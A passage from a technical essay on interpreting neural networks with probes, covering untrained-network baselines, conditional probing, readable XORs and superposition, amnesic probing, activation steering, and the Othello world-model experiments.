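| One block random | Also the weights of all the other blocks | The property's readability depends on that block |
| Earlier checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made the property easier to read |

Premise 3 of the argument from size is that a network without learned weights doesn't help the probe. Only the network whose weights are all random tests this premise as stated, and that network did help the probe on multiple-choice syllogisms.

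Keeping the trained embeddings in the untrained network makes for a stricter test of the claim that a model works something out. People who say this usually mean that the model's layers do it, not that the answer was already in its embeddings. With random embeddings, a probe trained on the coordinates of Paris learns nothing about Lyon, because the two vectors are unrelated. With Pythia's trained embeddings, it might learn a good deal. A comparison with a fully random network would wrongly credit the layers with this advantage.

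Random blocks can also make a property harder to read, as they did for the place names. A trained last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.40 would beat the random blocks at 0.38 but still be worse than the embeddings at 0.45, so the trained layer should have to beat both. The size of the random weights also affects how much the blocks blur the embeddings, so more than one size is worth trying.

For a stricter baseline, one can train the embeddings for the task and leave the blocks random, as Zhong and Andreas did for addition and other algorithms. An earlier checkpoint is also a strict baseline, but if it scores as well as the final model, the model may have learned the task before that checkpoint or may never have learned it.

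### Adding the input to the probe

An alternative is to compare the representation with the input directly. One way is to train one probe on the representation and another on a baseline, such as the word's embedding, and subtract the second score from the first. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* that this subtraction can hide what a representation contributes.

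Suppose a word's tag has 2 bits of entropy. The word itself supplies 1.5 bits, and the representation supplies the 0.5 bits that depend on context. The representation contains exactly the information the word lacks, but subtracting the word's contribution from the representation's gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 bit, which makes the representation look worse than useless.

Conditional probing gives the baseline $B$ to both probes. With $\phi(X)$ for the representation and square brackets for joining two vectors end to end, the measure is

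$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

Perf is the probe's held-out performance, and the vector of zeros is a placeholder for the representation. In the example, the first probe gets all 2 bits and the second gets 1.5, so the representation adds 0.5 bits. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline.

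Hewitt and colleagues used this to settle whether ELMo's first layer beats its second on parts of speech only because it makes the word itself easier to identify, which Hewitt and Liang had left open. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, subtracting | Layer 2, subtracting | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
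| Part of speech, fine tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

When both probes are given the word's embedding, the first layer's lead on parts of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01 or 0.02, so much of that lead came from the word itself. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the information about parts of speech that context adds stays readable much deeper into the network than the earlier method suggested. For names of people and places, and for sentiment, conditioning on the embedding did not change how the layers compared.

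Conditional probing still needs an untrained network as a control. Suppose the baseline is two input bits and the representation is a random hidden unit that lets a linear probe compute their XOR. Conditional probing attributes the full 1 bit of information about the XOR to the representation, although the unit has learned nothing. To avoid this, the researcher could add an untrained network's activations to the baseline along with the input.

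### Classifiers that receive only the text

For properties of whole texts, the usual baseline is a classifier trained on word counts. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used one when they probed five language models for facts that matter when people assign blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. In one of their stories, a platoon leader orders a strike on a building although he knows workers are inside.

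For these two properties, the linear probes came close to 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, where guessing gets 50%. In most layers of those three models, the probes also beat a TF-IDF baseline, which counts the words in each story and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Yu and colleagues do not report the same for the two smallest models, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, so the probes on those models may have found little that a word count would miss.

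The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the baseline received only the story. Yu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before judging, and took the vector at the point where the model gives its judgment, so the probe could also use whatever the model had already written about the character's intentions. A word count over both the story and the model's reasoning would be a fairer baseline.

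Adding features to a baseline doesn't always make it stronger. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect whether a benchmark was in a model's training data by checking whether a probe could distinguish the benchmark's items from comparable new ones. The two sets might also differ in wording or length, so a natural measure is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a classifier that uses only such surface features.

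Braun tried this measure on simulated data in which every item was new to the model. A sound test should have given a false positive in about 5% of runs. This one did so in 3% of runs when the baseline had 96 features, but in 99% when it had 1,200. Each run had only a few hundred items, too few to fit that many features well, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% as features were added. The probe could then beat the larger baseline more easily, which produced the false positives.

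A baseline is also an estimate and has its own error. In Braun's tests on real models, one result seemed significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline that the final method subtracts. A careful researcher would therefore try text classifiers of several sizes, choose the best on validation data and report how much its score varies.

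### A perfect score on three kinds of reasoning

A word count might have prevented a more basic mistake that Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, reproduced on purpose. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently, and took 250 problems for each kind from a different benchmark:

- **Deduction:** LogiQA 2.0, logic problems with four options.
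- **Induction:** ARC-Challenge, science questions with four options.
- **Abduction:** αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses explains them better.

One study trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the kind of reasoning from the vector at each prompt's last token. At layer 32 of 40, the probe reached 100% accuracy in cross-validation, and none of 5,000 label shuffles produced a comparable score. Many papers would take this as evidence that the model has a separate way of reasoning for each kind of problem.

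But every deductive problem came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC-Challenge and every abductive one from αNLI. A probe could get the same perfect score by recognising the benchmark, and shuffling the labels can't reveal that shortcut.

Comparing layer 32 with the token embedding wouldn't have revealed it either. The prompts all end in the same words, so the last token's embedding is the same for every problem and a probe on it can only guess. Accuracy rises from chance in the early layers to 100% later. Copying a few facts about the prompt to its last token would produce the same rise, even though it might look like reasoning developing. A classifier that counted words over the whole prompt would probably have told science questions from logic problems easily.

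To show that the probe relied on format, Sahoo and colleagues predicted the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from each activation vector and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, almost exactly chance, and they conclude that format explains all of the separation.

This test was bound to give roughly that result. Knowing the benchmark is equivalent to knowing the label, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts makes the average vectors of the three groups almost equal. As in the XOR calculation, using the vectors then does not improve a linear probe's performance on its training data. Subtracting whatever part-of-speech tags predict would likewise ruin a perfect part-of-speech probe. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal, and leave a version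 without the benchmark labels to future work.

Their check on the number of options also gave a puzzling result, an accuracy of 33.3%. Only αNLI has two options, so a classifier given this number should identify every αNLI problem and guess between the other two benchmarks, for an accuracy of about 67%. When they left out αNLI and used only the problems with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the only cue.

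They also looked for differences in what the model wrote by comparing each solution with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. In another test, they pushed the activations from one kind of reasoning towards another while the model retried problems it had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% when the pushes were in random directions. This difference was not significant (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 problems and was unlikely to detect a moderate effect.

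The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. The study shows that the perfect score could have come entirely from recognising the benchmark, but not that it did. Testing this would require problems of all three kinds that share the same format, subject matter and vocabulary.

### Training can supply the ingredients

Suppose a probe does far better on the trained model than on a hundred random networks, whether or not those networks use trained embeddings, and far better than any classifier on the text. Training has then made the property much easier to read, but the trained network may still not have computed it.

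Consider evenness again, in a model with a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. In an untrained copy, every number has an unrelated random vector, so a probe scores about 50% on numbers it wasn't trained on. Suppose training arranges the numbers around a circle by their last digit, without any feature for evenness. The MLP probe with five hidden units can then score 100% on new numbers. The gap between the trained and untrained models is 50 points, as large as it could be, even though the probe itself computes evenness from the last digit.

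The same could happen with zebra puzzles. A trained model might turn "Bob is directly left of Carol" into a clear record of who is next to whom, which random layers would not do. If a probe could combine such records to get even a few answers right, it would beat the untrained baseline although the model itself had not solved any puzzles.

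## Readable does not mean computed

Researchers need a testable definition of "computed" to distinguish a model that has solved a puzzle from one that has only recorded the clues clearly.

We say that a model has computed a property if its trained weights turn the input into a variable that stands for the property, and if the property's readability is not just a by-product of mixing many features in a high-dimensional space. A variable here is something in the activations that takes the same value whenever the answer is the same, whatever else is in the input. An untrained network preserves everything in the prompt, so a property can be present without being computed. A property can also be decodable without being computed, as when an MLP probe uses a number's last digit to work out whether the number is even.

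This definition suggests three tests:

- Randomising the learned weights should make the property much harder to read.
- A probe trained in one setting should also work in others.
- The property should be easier to read than other combinations of the same ingredients.

Researchers rarely run the last test. There are 126 ways to split the ten digits into two groups of five, and even-odd is one of them. If a linear probe learns all 126 splits equally well, the model has probably just given each digit its own direction. If the even-odd split is much easier to read than the other 125, the model has probably computed whether the digit is even.

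### The XOR of arbitrary features

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2024 that language models that linearly represent two features often also represent their XOR, even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to prove him wrong. A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from the two features alone, so the activations would have to contain a further direction, and Marks saw no reason for a model to have one.

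He used LLaMA-2-13B and 3,000 true and false statements about where cities are, half of them negated, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." He put "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest, so each input had three binary features: who spoke, whether the statement was negated and whether it was true. He then trained linear probes on the layer 14 vector at the final full stop.

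Marks found that a linear probe could predict the XOR of two features almost perfectly in every case he tried. One of these was the XOR of speaker and negation, which seems useless for predicting the next word. A linear probe could still read this XOR after Marks subtracted the average vector of the negated statements from each negated statement, and likewise for the non-negated ones, although it could no longer detect negation itself.

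The result may not hold for every model. One commenter tried a similar experiment on another model and got over 90% for each of two features but at most 75% for their XOR, which a probe can reach without an XOR direction. Some of Marks's other probes scored well below 50%, which he traced to the small dataset. If the training set happened to contain most of the true statements about India, the test set contained most of the false ones. He therefore repeated the experiment with 10,000 generated texts.

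### What each explanation predicts

Marks and the people who replied to him proposed several reasons why a model might make useless XORs readable.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Random nonlinear layers create XOR directions by chance | XORs are also readable after shuffling the weights |
| XORs are by-products of useful computation, for example because the model represents A slightly differently when B is present | Shuffling removes them, and in the trained model they are faint |
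| The model computes XORs that help it predict text | Useful XORs are strong and useless ones are missing |
| The model computes many combinations early on in case later layers need them | Useless XORs are readable, but fewer remain in a model trained to be sparse |

To test the first explanation, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of LLaMA's weight matrices and repeated the probing. He concluded that chance was probably not the cause. However, a commenter found that XORs became readable in a stack of ten random layers, though only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Transformers do represent many features redundantly, but perhaps not redundantly enough to produce this effect.

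The XOR directions were also weak. When Marks ranked directions by how much the vectors varied along them, negation appeared along the first and the speaker along the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. This fits the by-product explanation, which Marks thought most likely, although it surprised him that so many weak signals could add up to almost perfect accuracy.

Another reason to think that XORs are usually faint is that probes often work on texts somewhat different from the ones they were trained on. Suppose a model represents A with strength 1 and the XOR of A and B with strength $s$, along perpendicular directions. A researcher trains a probe for A on texts where B is always absent. On those texts the XOR is the same as A, so the best flat boundary uses both directions, with weights 1 and $s$, and separates the classes with a score of $1 + s^2$. On texts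 where B is always present, the XOR is the opposite of A, so the score falls to $1 - s^2$. If A and the XOR were equally strong, the score would be 0 and the probe could only guess. At $s = 0.3$, the score only falls from 1.09 to 0.91. For probes to work on different texts as often as they do, most XORs must be weaker than the features they combine.

A model also can't make every XOR of many features readable at once. A set of $n$ features has $2^n$ possible XORs, one for each subset, and a commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that reading them all without error takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions are therefore enough for at most 24 features. The pairwise XORs that Marks tested require far fewer dimensions.

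### Computation in superposition

Later theory explains how so many combinations could become readable. A network stores features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. It does this by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, which works because only a few are active at a time. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) says that a layer computes in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons.

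Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, consider a layer that must compute "A and B" for every pair of features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two of them are active, instead of using one neuron per pair. Averaging the neurons connected to both A and B then gives a reading of "A and B". Other features add noise to this reading, but the noise is small if the average includes enough neurons and few features are active at once.

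They also prove that training is unnecessary. A wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights makes every such pair readable, with high probability. To see why, divide the neurons into those whose weights for A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. With standard Gaussian weights, the average outputs are:

| Active features | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
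|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A linear probe that subtracts one average from the other detects "A and B", even though none of the layer's weights were adjusted to detect it. In a transformer, the vector also still contains A and B, so the probe can combine all three into the XOR.

However, the theorems have little bearing on networks of realistic size. In the hand-designed version, the required width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that this factor is about 25 billion for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1 in each reading, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, which is more than one neuron for each of the 500 billion pairs of features.

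It is also unclear how often trained networks compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that one small trained network does, but reports that an earlier toy model does not. If large models do it too, readability is a poor guide to what they compute. According to one reply to Marks, when a network learns any one Boolean operation on two features in this way, the others become readable too, because the same neurons serve for all of them. A probe could then read "A xor B" from a network whose task required only "A or B".

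Hänni and colleagues also distinguish two standards of linear readability. Under the weaker standard, a flat boundary separates the two classes, possibly by a tiny margin. Under the stricter one, a weighted sum of the activations comes within a small error of 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Later layers can combine features that meet the stricter standard but may be unable to combine those that meet only the weaker one. Probe accuracy measures the weaker standard, so reporting the margin as well would help show whether the network can use a feature.

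### How many groupings a linear reader can recover

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decode recordings from the brain. Many neurons respond to combinations of features, which is called mixed selectivity. For example, a neuron might respond to a red shape only during a particular task. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that mixed selectivity is important for complex tasks.

Mixing features within neurons increases the number of groupings that a linear probe can recover. Three yes-or-no features give eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups in 256 ways. If every neuron responds to only one feature, the average responses to the eight conditions form the corners of a box, and a flat boundary can produce 104 of the 256 groupings. If mixing moves the eight points into general position in seven or more dimensions, a flat boundary can produce all 256.

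If a linear probe can recover almost any grouping of the inputs, the representation has many dimensions, but the brain or network hasn't necessarily computed any particular grouping. The right answers to a set of logic puzzles are one such grouping, and the probe might recover them for the same reason it recovers the others.

Testing a reader on new conditions can distinguish the two cases. Suppose a researcher trains a reader for A without the two conditions in which B and C are both present. If the conditions are the corners of a box, the reader will also get these two right, because A shifts the responses in the same direction everywhere. If the eight conditions have unrelated vectors, the reader will do no better than chance on these two, even though it could have learned any of the 256 groupings if trained on all eight conditions.

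### How much of the representation a property accounts for

Another way to detect mixing is to reverse the probe. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) measure both how well the representation predicts some variables and how well those variables predict the representation. In a simulation, their networks received a complicated random transformation of two numbers. These were the results with 1,024 hidden units, where 1 means perfect prediction:

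| Network | Predicting the two numbers from the representation | Predicting the representation from the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the numbers | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Same, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An ordinary linear probe would find no difference between these networks, even though the two numbers linearly explain almost all of the variation in the last network and less than half of it in the random one.

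Real models fall in between. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with people and animals and probed DINOv3, an image model, for their positions. The model's activations explained 88% of the variation in the positions, compared with up to 66% for an untrained copy. In the other direction, the positions explained 18% of the variation in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's.

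They also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another, an approach they relate to earlier work by Bernardi and colleagues on brain recordings. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained model's directions for position therefore carry over in part to the new style, as one would expect of a variable.

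A low score in the reverse direction doesn't rule out computation. A model might compute an answer and store it along one direction among thousands, where it accounts for little of the activations. Of three versions of DINOv3, the largest gave the most accurate readings of position, yet position accounted for the smallest share of its activations. A high score doesn't prove computation either, because much of a model's activations could reflect something it copied from the input.

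The encoding probe, from Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, compares several properties at once. It works as follows:

1. Describe each input by several sets of features, such as its words, its grammar and its speaker.
2. Train a linear regression to predict the model's activations from all of these features, and record the share of the variation it fails to explain.
3. Remove one set of features, retrain, and record how much that share rises.

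The rise measures what the removed features contribute beyond the others. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound 70.3% of the time. But in the encoding probe, speech sounds accounted for more of the activations than the speaker did. After the model was trained further to identify speakers, a probe could still read speech sounds from its top layers well above chance, although these sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations.

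Shen and colleagues also tested whether a grammar probe was only recognising words. In BERT, removing the grammatical features made the prediction worse even when the regression still had the words, so grammar added to the prediction beyond what the words contributed.

For a logic puzzle, one could predict the activations from the clues and check whether adding the answer improves the prediction. But the clues determine the answer, so a flexible enough regression could compute the answer from them, and adding it would then improve nothing. A linear regression would attribute to the answer any variation that correlates with it, including by-products of mixing. A fair test would therefore also add other, equally complicated but uninteresting functions of the clues, and check whether the real answer improves the prediction more than they do.

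Changes during training might also help show whether a readable feature is only a by-product. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. They measured how sensitive the models' prediction error was to the directions that a linear probe used, compared with random directions and with those of a control task. This sensitivity peaked before the steepest rise in probe scores for 11 of the 12 properties in one model and for 9 in the other. For some properties it then fell while the probe scores stayed high. If the XOR of speaker and negation is only a by-product, its direction should show no such peak during training.

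### Why computed variables are often linearly readable

Many researchers expect a linear probe to be able to read whatever a model computes, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that networks represent some of them this way. They consider the strong version false because researchers have found that models represent days of the week in circles and numbers in spirals. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't show that other features lack one.

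One argument for the hypothesis is based on the transformer's design. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that attention heads pass on information through linear maps and another linear map turns the final vector into a score for each token. If a later component reads a feature as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the activations $h$, all inputs with the same value of the feature must have the same $w \cdot h$, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. The feature therefore has a fixed direction that works in every context.

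The proof assumes that a linear map reads the feature, so it can't show that models have to store features this way. A transformer's nonlinear MLP layers also read the vector. Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem with two earlier theoretical arguments, which apply only to the last layer.

Saurez and colleagues tested their explanation by training a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the vector that the MLP received reached only about 20%. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those training runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle. In the other runs, the MLP presumably did the last part of the computation, much as an MLP probe can.

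So there is some reason to expect a linear probe to find what a model computes, especially near the output, but a property the probe can read isn't necessarily one the model computes. A model might compute 100 features, all of them linearly readable, and make the XOR of every pair readable as a by-product. There are 4,950 pairs, so the model would have computed only about 2% of the readable properties. Researchers don't choose properties at random, and a meaningful one is more likely to be among the 100, but its readability wouldn't show that it was.

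A network trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello gives a clearer example of a computed variable. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes were poor at identifying what was on each square, while MLP probes did much better. On a network with random weights, the MLP probes were hardly better than the linear ones and were wrong about a quarter of the time.

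Nanda and colleagues then found, according to Lee and colleagues, that linear probes on the Othello network distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. So in the Othello network, unlike in LLaMA in Marks's experiment, one grouping was easy to read but its XOR with another feature was not. Mixing alone probably would not favour the grouping that is most useful for choosing a move.

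### Partial cues and hidden solutions

A probe trained on thousands of labelled answers can also learn to combine hints that the model never combines. For example, in a zebra puzzle with five houses, the clue "Bob is directly left of Carol" rules out house 1 for Carol. Suppose half of the statements about where Carol lives are true, and the false ones name each of the four wrong houses equally often. A probe that answers "false" for house 1 and "true" for every other house gets all of the true statements and a quarter of the false ones right. Its accuracy is 62.5%, slightly higher than the 60.25% that Zhang and colleagues' probe reached on hard true-or-false puzzles with Qwen.

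Not every question has such a clue, but some have several weak ones, and combining them gives a more accurate answer. If eleven independent clues are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time. The model may record all of these clues without combining them, because nothing in its training required it to.

Readable XORs would give a probe even more information to use. Marks considers prompts that contain a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment is positive or negative. The statement is correct if the label matches the review, which no single word reveals. But if the XOR of "contains 'great'" and "contains 'positive'" is readable in the model's representation, a linear probe can judge many statements correctly from that XOR alone.

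A probe that beats the model's own answers therefore doesn't have to be reading a hidden solution. The opposing view is that the model has the answer and fails to express it, perhaps because it handles the answer format badly or because it imitates the mistakes in human text. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this view, since their probe was more accurate than Qwen's written answers on most tasks. The two accounts make different predictions:

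| Test | If the model has a hidden solution | If the probe combines hints |
|---|---|---|
| New types of problem | The probe keeps much of its accuracy, provided that the model marks right answers in a similar way | Accuracy falls towards chance, because the hints are different |
| Questions that need more steps | Accuracy stays high up to some number of steps | Accuracy falls as soon as one or two clues are not enough |
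| Particular errors | The probe makes the same mistakes as the model does when asked in other ways | The probe makes mistakes where the hints are misleading |

Marks's truth probes trained on statements by "Alice" worked on statements by "Bob", but those trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones. Failure to transfer is weaker evidence than success, because a model could solve two types of problem but store the answers differently.

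On true-or-false zebra puzzles, the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' probe drops sharply between the easy and medium levels. The probe therefore seems to be reading hints about the answer rather than a solution the model has computed. But the larger puzzles also have more clues, which may be harder for the model to encode. A better test would keep the puzzle the same and compare questions that one clue can settle with questions that need most of the clues.

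Ye and colleagues' small mathematics model does well on two of these tests, because their probe stayed accurate on long chains of dependence and tended to make the same errors as the model. For Qwen, the probe's confidence in the right answer barely predicted whether the written answer would be right. This is evidence against an internal solution that shapes what Qwen writes, but the result would be the same if Qwen had a solution that did not reach its written answer.

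Asking the same question in several formats could help. If Qwen's activations wrongly put Carol in house 3, a multiple-choice probe should choose house 3, and so should the model when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Agreement on the same wrong house across many puzzles would be hard to explain if only the probe combined the hints. The researcher would still have to check that house 3 isn't the answer that the most obvious clues suggest, since the same misleading hint could lead both the model and the probe to the wrong answer.

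## Computed does not mean used

Suppose a model computes in its sixth layer whether a number is even, and a linear probe on that layer classifies every new number correctly. If we then change the weights of all the later layers so that they don't use the direction the probe reads, the probe will be just as accurate even if the model's output changes, because the probe receives only the sixth layer's output.

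Controls such as random labels, untrained networks and tests on new types of input can't show whether a model uses a property, because they only compare probe scores at the chosen layer. Those scores don't depend on what happens in later layers, so a researcher has to look at how those layers respond.

A network's representation can contain properties the network doesn't use, even though training rewards it only for computing things that reduce its error. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a result can remain readable long after the model last uses it. A property can also be present because it comes with something else the network needs, or because it was already in word vectors trained for another purpose.

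### Training on data where the property cannot help

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks keep information that their task does not require. The task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples with mixed tenses. They then tested whether an MLP probe with 200 hidden units could tell past from present tense in new sentences. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for whether the object was.

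Restricting the networks' training data made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. For a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence, the tense probe scored 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it was trained on the past tense alone. Guessing would score 50%. Across four kinds of network and three properties, the largest difference was 2.6 points.

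Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the same recurrent network started from random word vectors, the tense probe's score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Restricting the training data made little difference with random vectors, just as with pretrained ones.

The filter's rule for detecting tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels on only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. More importantly, the study is better evidence that networks retain information their task doesn't require than that they compute it. The pretrained vectors for "walked" and "walk" already differ, and an untrained network might also have scored about 60%.

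A synthetic version avoids the problem with the filter. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b", and inserted a "c" further along in half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task equally well and retained less information about the "c", so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason a network keeps information it doesn't need.

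### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use directly by removing the property and measuring the damage:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on the model's vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector $h$ its component along the probe's direction $w$, which gives $h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$. With more than two classes, do this for every direction the probe uses.
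3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does no more than a point better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the cleaned vectors to the rest of the model and see how its output changes.

Removing any directions from a vector might harm the model, so the study also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. A property counts as used only if removing its directions does more damage than removing the random ones.

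They applied the method to BERT's last layer, where the only remaining step is to predict the word at each position. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it was predicting, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
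|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probing and removal give the most clearly different results for phrase boundaries. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Probe accuracy is only seven points higher for coarse parts of speech, yet removing them lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points. Without them, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences.

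Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and effect on behaviour. But they tested only six properties, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Their results for phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can compute a property without using it.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves only 30, and word prediction accuracy falls to 12.3%. When the researchers hid each word from BERT, as in its training, random and targeted removal both reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. They conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but removing so many directions would almost certainly have reduced accuracy whether or not BERT used those relations.

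To check that it had removed only the intended property, "Amnesic Probing" gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its final step. This restored word prediction for most properties, but for grammatical relations accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information as well.

Even a clean removal can mislead if the model uses the features from which the probe computes a property, rather than the property itself. For example, a network might have a separate direction for each last digit but none for evenness, so the probe has to combine the digit directions to compute it. Removing the probe's direction would make the digits harder to tell apart. If the network then made more arithmetic mistakes, it would look as if it had been using evenness, even if it had used only the digits.

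A removal that does no damage is also hard to interpret, because later layers may restore what was removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The effect of a removal also varies by layer. With the words hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers, so BERT may use them there but not in the top layers, where they are still readable.

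### Pushing along a direction

One can also push the activations along a direction instead of removing it. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did both with the direction that best separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B. Pushing the activations at layer 18 towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, even though the prompts were in English. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced 2.7%.

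Removing the direction had much less effect. With Chinese prompts, 89% of the output was Chinese, and this did not change when Srivastav removed the direction from an early or middle layer. Only removing it from the last layer reduced the share substantially, to 17.6%. Removing it earlier may fail because later layers still have access to the Chinese prompt.

The push at layer 18 was five times the average distance between English and Chinese vectors, so it may have moved the activations well outside their normal range. The result shows that later layers respond to this direction, but they might depend on it much less without the push. A push of three times the average distance at layer 17 still gave 94.9% Chinese, mostly as fluent text, so the model was probably not just malfunctioning.

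### Editing the board in an Othello network

The best-known case in which probes and interventions agree is a network trained on Othello moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* describes an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million random legal games, given only as lists of moves. Its top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

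The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers, in percent.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9 | 20.4–23.1 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 25.4–26.4 | 1.7–11.3 |

An MLP probe that could work out the board from the moves by itself would also have done well on the untrained network.

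To test whether the network used the board, the researchers changed one square in its activations. They adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output for that square changed from, say, a white disc to a black one, and repeated this from the fourth layer upwards. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

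A second set of 1,000 tests used edited boards that could never arise in a real game. The error was even lower, at 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. The network can't have memorised which moves follow such boards, so it must apply something like the rules to the board in its activations. The edits weren't fitted to produce the desired moves either, because the researchers chose them only to change the probe's output.

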